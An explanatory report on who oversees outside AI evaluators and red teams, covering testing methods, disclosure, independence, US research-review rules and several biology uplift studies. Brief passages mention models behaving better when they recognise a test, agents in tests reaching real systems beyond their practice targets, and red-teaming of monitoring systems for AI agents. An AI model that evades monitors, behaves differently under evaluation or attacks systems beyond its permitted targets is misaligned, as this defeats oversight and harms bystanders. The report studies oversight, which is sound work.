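# Who Oversees Independent AI Evaluators and Red Teams

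## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what can go wrong

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them for dangerous abilities and flaws, and so do outside consultancies, nonprofits, university groups and individuals. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system and is neither its developer nor a government body. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, counted only a few dozen such organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in September 2026.

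Much now depends on this small field. That same month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers do so. The usual argument for outside testing is that without it developers "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). But testing can itself do harm, and when neither a developer nor a government runs the test, it is often unclear who is responsible for preventing that harm.

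### The kinds of outside evaluator

Some outside evaluators are firms that developers pay. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's job is to attack Anthropic's models in search of flaws, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic grants the access and pays for the work directly, although it has said that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. As for publication, Anthropic said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to it, and Faculty fits that description.

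Grant-funded nonprofits work on different terms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. Developers still decide whether METR sees a model before release, but METR publishes its own findings, as it did in September 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, does take some company money. It asks some firms to cover its costs, declines funding in other cases, and discloses which it did.

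Academics mostly test models that are already on sale or free to download, so they seldom need special permission. Universities and research funders usually pay, and the researchers decide what to publish. Nigam Shah and Jonathan Chen, whose work Stanford HAI featured in October 2026, spent three years building progressively harder tests of medical AI.

An embedded evaluator has access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which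 METR may criticise in public. A grant-funded nonprofit can therefore also be an embedded evaluator in some engagements.

The last group is individual researchers who test without asking permission. They need only an account or a downloaded model, they or their employers pay for the work, and nobody else controls publication. The best-known example comes from the 2024 workshop, where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. Carlini had started out as a penetration tester, someone who breaks into software at its owner's request. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. Carlini knew of no such rules for AI flaws, and the procedure was to write a paper and put it online.

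### Four ways of testing

"Evaluation" is the general term. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds, though some evaluations examine a company's safety procedures instead. Four methods need to be distinguished because they carry different risks.

A benchmark run gives a system a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. Much of the scoring is automatic. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), repeatable methods mark each item without direct human judgement, often using another language model. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The model beat every human expert's score on fixed tests of expert knowledge. It also did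 well on longer tasks that it had to carry out step by step, but that evidence was less conclusive.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. It argues that AI red-teamers now look for flaws in the model and neglect everything around it. That is true of much of the work, but not all of it. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and had found several new vulnerabilities. Red-teaming can prove that a flaw exists, but it yields no score, and an attack may fail only because the attacker was unlucky or short of time.

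An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much AI help improves people's performance on a task, compared with people working without it. A simple version would take a hundred volunteers with no training in biology, randomly give half of them a chatbot and internet access and the other half internet access alone, and ask everyone to plan the same laboratory procedure. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' results estimates how much the chatbot helped. A benchmark cannot measure this, because novices may fail to obtain or use information the model can provide.

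An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against evidence or a set standard, usually using unpublished material. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) examined the argument alongside non-public documents and, in the original version of its review, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR called this an external review, which is probably a more accurate term than "audit", because an audit in the accounting sense requires an agreed standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that technical standards for testing the most capable models are lacking. It also warns that reviewers who work from documents see how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it performs under stress.

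### What can go wrong

Testing an AI system can harm the people who take part. Majumdar and colleagues note that red-teamers may suffer psychological harm from handling harmful content and from thinking like an attacker. Volunteers in an uplift study face other hazards, such as following a chatbot's bad advice in a real laboratory or leaving with dangerous knowledge. Benchmark runs usually involve no volunteers, so this risk depends heavily on the method.

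Tests can also endanger bystanders' computer systems. An agent told to attack a practice target may reach a real one, as happened in several developers' tests in 2026. Outside evaluators use similar methods, though in August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Any evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR reported in the same update that thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to access internal data. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

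Outside testing can also release dangerous information. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains questions, and ideally answers, about making one. Publishing the full test allows other scientists to check it, but anyone else can learn from it too. For results in biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure: to the public, to trusted experts or to nobody. Material would be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* instead favors as much transparency as possible by default, with exceptions for sensitive details. The two approaches may agree about a recipe for a pathogen, but they will differ on the many results where nobody is sure how great the danger is.

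Misleading results are the least visible of these harms and perhaps the most common. A result can reassure people about a dangerous model or alarm them about a harmless one, and time pressure makes both mistakes more likely. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, states in AEF-1, its voluntary standard on operating conditions and disclosure, that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Evaluators' own use of AI can introduce errors too. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent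 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Permission, approval and checks on the tester

People discussing oversight tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether someone may test a system, whether a particular study needs approval, and who checks the tester. The hypothetical study of a hundred volunteers raises all three.

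A nonprofit that wants to test an AI model in a study involving human volunteers and a hazardous topic faces three questions. The first is whether it may run the study, which depends on the developer's terms of use, the law about access to computers and, if the model is unreleased, the developer's willingness to share it. The second is whether an ethics committee or a safety board must approve the study first. This can depend on who pays, where the work happens and what the volunteers do. The third concerns the nonprofit itself, across all its studies, and includes whether its staff are competent, whether its income biases it and whether it can keep a secret.

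Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. When OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5, it permitted testing but did not certify SecureBio's methods. An ethics committee can approve a study that still breaches a developer's terms of use. Carlini's attacks on models involved no volunteers, so a committee that protects volunteers had little to review, but the attacks still raised hard questions about permission and disclosure.

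The third question has the weakest answer at present. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that no clear framework established which evaluators were trustworthy, or in what areas. Accreditation schemes are only now being developed. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, but they did so voluntarily.

### Independence as a matter of degree

Nearly every outside evaluator calls itself independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators would meet a strict reading of that standard. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Faculty's parent company is a major customer of Anthropic's. METR refuses company money but, as NPR reported, has disclosed that free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers,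 and that some of its staff have close friends or relatives who work for them. AVERI, a nonprofit that researches AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Money is only one way an evaluator can be tied to a developer. The developer may also choose the evaluator, set the length of the test, decide which employees the evaluator can speak to, or edit the report. An evaluator may be independent in some of these respects but not others, even within a single organisation. Under its published principles, SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and writing of its public reports. Yet Reuters places it in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish, which seems at odds with those principles.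 Unaffiliated researchers with ordinary accounts have the fewest ties but also the least access, since they cannot see training records or internal safeguards.

### Too little oversight and too much

Rules for outside testing can fail by allowing harmful tests or by blocking useful ones. Without oversight, even a well-meaning evaluator can carelessly injure volunteers, let an agent loose on a stranger's server or publish something close to a weapons manual. But any control over testing can also be used to stop it. Requiring red-teamers to get the developer's consent would prevent some reckless tests, but also some that developers find embarrassing. A government that licensed evaluators could withhold licences from its critics, and even an honest licensing scheme would burden individuals most, because they have no legal department to handle the paperwork.

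Developers have real secrets to protect, which makes it hard to decide what evaluators should be allowed to disclose. Reuters reported that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that a company's most valuable secrets can be the same facts an outsider needs to judge a model's risks.

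The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

SecureBio tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate secrecy in its own rules. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, does not let developers cut a result because it is unfavourable, and states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. That seems about right as a principle, but readers still have to trust SecureBio because they cannot check its redactions without seeing the withheld material.

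## Review that depends on who pays

Whether a study needs approval before it starts often depends on who funds it. Under funder-based review, the organisation that pays for research requires ethical or safety review as a condition of funding. Researchers who don't take that funding don't have to meet the condition, so one laboratory may need a committee's approval for an experiment that another can run without it. This leaves much AI testing uncovered, because the most detailed US requirements come with federal grants, while METR is funded by donations and Anthropic pays for Faculty's work.

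### From grant terms to a committee

A funder writes the review requirement into the terms of its award, which the recipient accepts along with the money. The recipient then sends its planned work to a committee, usually one it set up itself, which approves the plan, asks for changes or rejects it. If the recipient breaks the terms, the funder can suspend payments, cancel the award or bar the recipient from applying again.

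The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, makes its current safety rules for experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). An institution with NIH support that does such work must register a biosafety committee with the agency, file yearly updates on its membership and report significant accidents within thirty days. Under a draft that NIH published in August 2026, a senior official would instead sign a written assurance that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. The draft would also extend the rules to laboratory work with natural disease agents and toxins. Public comment closed on October 19, and in late November Harvard Medical School's tracker of research rules still listed the draft as under consideration.

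Under this system, NIH relies on the institution's committee and on documents in which the institution vouches for that committee. NIH does not examine every experiment itself.

Some conditions apply to a single project and others to the whole institution that receives the money. NIH's biosafety rules are of the wider sort. The federal rules on human volunteers are narrower, so a university can hold hundreds of federal grants and still run a privately funded study that those rules do not touch. (Many universities review such studies anyway under their own policies, and a few states have laws covering all research on people.)

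### When a test of a model has a human subject

The Common Rule is the US federal policy protecting people who take part in research that the government conducts or supports. Some twenty departments and agencies apply it. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve any covered study before it starts, unless the study is exempt. Funders check for this approval. In a notice that Warner, a research administrator at the University of California, Irvine, forwarded to colleagues, NIH reminds grantees that they must certify IRB approval for "all nonexempt human subjects research". If an institution materially fails to comply with the Common Rule, the agency can suspend or end its support for the project.

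Whether a federally supported AI test falls under the rule depends on two legal definitions. The first defines "research" as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An evaluation can therefore count as research, depending on its purpose. A test of how much a chatbot helps novices would count if it aimed to learn about chatbots in general, but might not if it was meant only to tell one developer whether one product is ready for release. Evaluators who publish usually have some general aim, though publication alone does not determine whether a test is research.

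The second definition is of "human subject", a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, and then uses or analyses them. The term also covers a living individual about whom a researcher obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information, or samples, that can identify the person. Interaction includes ordinary communication. Intervention includes physical procedures such as drawing blood, but also "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes, according to an NIH notice on the website of Washington University in St. Louis.

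Whether an evaluation has human subjects depends largely on the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. An automated benchmark run has none because it yields information only about a model. Red-teaming usually has none either, even though people type the attacks, because the researchers record how the model responds. The red-teamers become subjects if the researchers also measure which of them succeed, or how hours of violent material affect them. People who grade a model's answers likewise become subjects once the researchers start studying them.

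An uplift study clearly has human subjects. It manipulates volunteers' environment by giving a chatbot to some and not others, and its results describe how well each person did. Human subjects are easier to overlook when a benchmark compares a model with people. To report that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score, SecureBio needed scores from experts who had taken the same tests. A federally funded researcher who recruited such experts and recorded their scores would probably be studying human subjects, even if the main result was about a model.

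The part of the definition about private information can also cover people who never agreed to take part in a study. A researcher who analyses real users' conversations with a chatbot, with names attached, is using identifiable private information. Nicholas Carlini's attacks, which extracted personal details from a model's training data, are harder to classify. Details from a public web page generally do not count as private under the rule, but a medical record accidentally included in the training data probably would.

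The hypothetical study in which a hundred volunteers plan a laboratory procedure, half of them with a chatbot, would meet both definitions, but it might not need full review even if a federal agency paid for it. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults if they are brief, harmless and painless and meet certain conditions on privacy. An afternoon of planning on paper might qualify, but several weeks at a laboratory bench would not. If a private donor paid for either version, the Common Rule would not apply.

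Neither definition depends on how hazardous the topic is. An automated test made up entirely of questions about dangerous pathogens has no human subject, while a survey about people's favourite chatbots does. The US government has separate conditions for hazardous subject matter.

### Dual-use biology

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, merged three earlier policies and applied to research that federal agencies fund or sponsor. Category 1 covered experiments with listed pathogens and toxins that researchers could reasonably expect to have one of nine results, such as making an agent resist treatment. Category 2 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and experiments that could make them more dangerous. The policy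 offered only voluntary guidance for computational work and did not cover organisations without federal funding.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or defeat a vaccine. It called for them to end funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight.

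The order made the financial penalties much heavier. Every federal life-science grant or contract must now include a term making compliance "material to the Government's payment decisions". The order ties that term to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who obtains federal money by deception. A researcher's violation can also count as the employer's, and either may lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

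The replacement arrived 441 days after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the list of pathogens. It applies to any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Federal money may not pay for such research at all. Work that only might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead after review, as follows:

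1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five people with life-science expertise weigh its risks and benefits before applying for the money.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, the researcher and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
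4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

If a funded project unexpectedly appears to cross the line, the researcher must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raised no such concern.

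This system is not yet fully in operation. The review body was due by October 18, 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' own guidance, 120 days (November 17, 2026) in one passage and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place, according to the policy and the NIH notice announcing it, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's tracker showed potentially dangerous projects at NIH still paused in late November.

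Rules for privately funded research are further off. The order required a strategy within 180 days to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money, and a proposal for any new laws needed to do so. The July 2026 policy leaves the subject to an interagency working group, and a footnote says that stopping all such research would take "additional statutory action". On November 17, 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the subject as something the group will explore.

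Federal conditions reach some private projects indirectly. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research against the definitions, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, and must report relevant privately funded work to their main federal funder each year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later, but that is no incentive for an institution that never intends to apply.

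### Why these policies miss a model's answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily and gets a correct, detailed answer. Under the 2024 policy, the exchange would not have been covered research, because both categories began with a physical agent or toxin and nobody handled one. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the older US frameworks have this gap because AI models produce new protein designs and synthetic sequences that fall outside rules built around agents and pathogens.

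Dropping the list has not solved the problem. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy covers many more organisms than its predecessor, but its gain-of-function definition still begins with "research with a biological agent". The policy expressly does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new forms of biological agents. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. That boundary makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents but less sense for AI evaluation, where the most dangerous thing a test produces may be a correct design, which exists before anyone enters a laboratory.

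The policy does count an "information hazard" among the serious harms to society that reviewers must consider, so its drafters knew that knowledge can be dangerous. But that harm matters only when a project already involves an agent. The policy also bans federal funding even for purely computational life-science research, however harmless, if it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government will convene a group to monitor developments where AI meets biology, but that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

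Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure how much sensitive biology is already public. They searched about 52,700 preprints (papers posted before peer review) for terms from US and international control lists, then had a language model score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches. The model flagged 232 of them on at least one criterion. This figure is rough because there was no large-scale human check of the scores, and on most of the 17 criteria the scores varied too much between runs to support even tentative conclusions. Still, a chatbot can summarise text like this for a novice, and reviewing an experiment before it is funded does little to control how the published description is used.

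Existing rules are more likely to cover an uplift study if it moves from paper to a laboratory. If volunteers at an NIH-supported university altered an organism's genes with a chatbot's help, the biosafety committee would normally have a role. An evaluator testing whether AI-designed sequences work would also need to order synthetic DNA or similar material. According to Harvard Medical School, recipients of federal funding must, starting by July 13, 2027, buy such material only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy.

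### What funders of AI evaluation require

Federal agencies publish their funding terms, most of which apply to AI studies as they would to any other project. An NIH-funded trial of a chatbot for doctors would need certified IRB approval. Under a draft that NIH released in November 2026, it would probably also need an approved plan for monitoring participants' safety, because the agency proposes to extend that requirement from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports. A presidential memorandum requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to run a security programme covering cybersecurity, insider threats, foreign travel and export controls. Donations such as METR's do not count towards that threshold.

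Terms written specifically for AI evaluation are much harder to find. No philanthropic funder in the field appears to publish a grant agreement that requires ethics review, controls on hazardous information or a minimum standard of security, and no government programme appears to publish conditions on these points designed specifically for AI tests. Unpublished agreements may well contain such terms, but an outsider cannot tell whether a donor asked an evaluator to have its volunteer studies reviewed, or whether the evaluator would lose its grant for leaking a dangerous result. The rules that are public tend to come from evaluators themselves. SecureBio, for example, says in its published principles that it withholds hazardous material, but a donor has no obvious way to enforce this.

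### Whether funders should be the gatekeepers

Funders can act fast. Two days after the May 2025 order, NIH announced that it would take no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18, NIH told institutions to search their portfolios for such projects and report them by June 30 (Elliott 2025). Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. Funders also have leverage over universities, which are best placed to supervise researchers. A university that may lose its own eligibility for funding because of one careless laboratory has good reason to watch all its laboratories.

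The same episode suggests that funders are quicker to stop research than to decide what should resume. Some projects have been on hold for well over a year while agencies work out how to review them. This is difficult partly because, under the definition, reviewers must judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and whether the harm to society would be significant. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined criteria that human and AI reviewers could apply. Without them, two committees could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

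Funders also have interests besides safety. NIH's standard award terms allow it, where the law permits, to end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", which could cover experiments that are unwelcome but not dangerous. UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*, summarising a report in The Guardian, describes a Chicago researcher who planned to test whether $500 a month would help young people with HIV keep up their treatment. NIH asked the researcher to drop the payments or find $1 million of the $1.3 million budget elsewhere, and the researcher switched to food and transport vouchers. A group called Grant Witness counted changes to about 8.5% of renewed NIH grants in 2026, compared with 0.4% in 2023. NIH says it reviewed grants to fund the most significant research, and the count does not show why each grant changed. But the Chicago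 case illustrates both weaknesses of funder-based review, because the objection does not appear to have been about participants' safety and would not have applied if someone else had paid.

In a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan argued for binding rules on the riskiest pathogen research, enforced by someone other than the scientists doing it and "the agencies paying for it". The Defender is a campaigning outlet, but Chan's argument does not depend on its politics. The review body in the 2026 policy is officially an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the agency that wants to fund the project makes the final decision. A separate regulator would avoid that conflict and could cover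 private work, but it would need a new law, which has not yet been passed.

Donors who fund AI evaluation could help much sooner. A few large ones could agree to require independent ethics review of every study involving volunteers and a written plan for handling hazardous results. They could also publish these terms so that others could check them. This would need no legislation and would cover many of the nonprofits that federal conditions miss. It would not cover Faculty, whose client is the developer, or an unpaid person testing a downloaded model at home.

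## Review by an institution's own committee

An evaluator can submit its research to a committee even when no funder requires it. In institutional review, the organisation conducting the research either runs its own committee, as large universities do, or hires one, as a small nonprofit can. These committees are fairly good at protecting volunteers. They do much less for everyone else, partly because US rules exclude most dangers to society from their review. In some countries, researchers are also allowed to ignore their advice.

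### One study, from application to monitoring

Suppose a nonprofit moves the hypothetical study of a hundred volunteers from paper to a laboratory, where beginners work for several weeks, half of them with a chatbot. The nonprofit would apply to an IRB, sending the research plan, recruitment advertisements, consent form and its plans for paying volunteers and storing their data. A US IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can consult outside experts, but they cannot vote.

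The committee first decides how closely to review a study. If the study is not exempt but carries no more risk than daily life and fits a category on a government list, one experienced member can approve it alone, though only the full committee can reject it. A study in which beginners handle bacteria for weeks would probably go to the full committee.

The committee also reads the consent form. Volunteers must learn what they will do, what could go wrong and that they may leave without penalty. In this study they should also know that the chatbot may give bad advice and that the researchers will record every query. The study's purpose is harder to explain. If the researchers say they want to know whether beginners can learn skills useful for making a virus, some people will drop out and others may become too interested. A large bonus for finishing is also a concern, because it can keep people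 in the study when they want to leave.

Next, the committee weighs risk against benefit. It asks whether the researchers can make the work safer, for instance by using harmless bacteria and keeping a supervisor in the room, and then whether the remaining risk is reasonable given the expected benefits to the volunteers and to science. Volunteers in an uplift study gain little except pay, so the value of the knowledge has to justify nearly all the risk. A study too small to answer its question is therefore hard to justify.

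After approval, researchers must report unexpected problems to the IRB. They must also get its permission before changing the plan, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger. The IRB reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend them, but it relies mostly on what the researchers tell it.

AI studies are hard for a committee to review in advance because the product can change partway through. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes an eight-week trial in which volunteers could use any model from three companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial. A plan this broad may spare researchers a new application when a model is released, but the committee can't examine advice from models that don't yet exist when it reviews the plan.

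### Committees for hire and voluntary pledges

An evaluator without its own committee can pay a commercial IRB to review its work. Hong and colleagues used Advarra, one of the largest in the United States, which mostly reviews medical trials. Commercial IRBs follow the same federal rules as university ones and are usually quicker, but they depend on fees from the people whose work they review.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, submitted a fake trial of an invented surgical gel to three commercial IRBs. Two rejected it, but the third approved it unanimously. A researcher needs only one approval, and no general US rule stops someone whom one IRB has turned down from trying another. The Food and Drug Administration considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews in 2002 and dropped the idea in 2006. (University committees have a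 conflict of their own, since they work for an employer that wants grants and publications.)

An organisation can also pledge to review all its research on people, whoever funds it. US institutions could once tick a box on a form filed with the government to extend the Common Rule to all their studies, which let federal regulators enforce the pledge. In 2017 the government said it planned to remove the box. Without the box, a pledge is the institution's own policy, and the institution decides what happens to someone who breaks it. A small evaluator could make the same pledge on its website, but outsiders could check it only if the evaluator named the committee that reviewed each study.

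### Biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee reviews the organisms and genetic material used in research, whereas an IRB protects the volunteers. NIH's current rules require the committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Researchers tell the committee which organisms and genes they will use and how they will contain them. The committee checks the facilities and the staff's training, and confirms a biosafety level from 1, for organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the most lethal. Advarra and other firms also run these committees for clients.

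NIH imposes its rules on institutions it supports, but since the 1970s the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has also applied them to work there with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined in a laboratory), regardless of who funds it. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two philanthropic funders. The Common Rule therefore probably did not require them to use an IRB, but the city probably required a biosafety committee.

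### Three studies of beginners in biology

No ethics committee would let volunteers make a biological weapon, so uplift studies use safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this substitution is unavoidable but makes the results less accurate, because success at the safe task may not predict success at the dangerous one. They suggest scoring how similar the two tasks are and testing whether the score predicts anything. They also list nine earlier public evaluations of harmful uses, nearly all by developers. Four did not report the number of participants, and only one released its data.

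The smallest of the recent studies comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab and so not an outside evaluator. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. All ten had internet access, and five, chosen at random, also had ChatGPT o1. Each person had three days to make *E. coli* bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin.

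On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test at the end confirmed the protein for only three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. Differences this small could easily be chance, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups even harder to compare.

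Los Alamos's own review board approved the study before anyone enrolled, and participants gave written consent. The laboratory paid for the work from its internal research programme, which uses federal money, so the board's approval was presumably compulsory. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend such review even for privately funded studies, because it helps establish that the research is legitimate.

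While designing the study, they also found that a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They concluded that the materials must stay harmless under any likely mistake, and that someone should watch the participants at all times.

Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the volunteers how to do the five tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt them.

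The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis devised after the fact, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

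The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform beginners' laboratory skills, but weak evidence that they did not help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Models have also improved greatly since then.

Advarra's IRB approved the study plan and every amendment. The volunteers took safety training and gave written consent. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and the researchers told them that if they left early, they would still be paid for the time they had spent. The researchers also chose materials that nobody could combine into something dangerous, including human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. They thank a biosafety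 committee in the acknowledgements.

Unusually, the trial also had a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each held one of the board's ten seats. Two seats did not give the funders control, but the Forum, an industry body, had a say in whether to publish results about its members' products.

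The third study was done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered questions about biology, sometimes with chatbots and sometimes with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, either with chatbots or with the internet alone.

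The chatbots helped much more here. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with a chatbot, which raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners with chatbots also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of questions that experts had tried. The comparison favors the beginners, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of chatbot users gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the models' safeguards. They used software to sort the participants' written comments, so the figure includes anyone who did not mention difficulty. That is weaker evidence than participants saying they had none.

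Zhang and colleagues mention no ethics committee in their section on ethics. They say they asked participants to leave personal details out of their notes and to keep the questions confidential. A committee may still have approved the study. Most participants in the written tasks were hourly on-site staff, and an IRB would normally ask whether they felt free to refuse. A biosafety committee would have had nothing to review, because nobody handled an organism.

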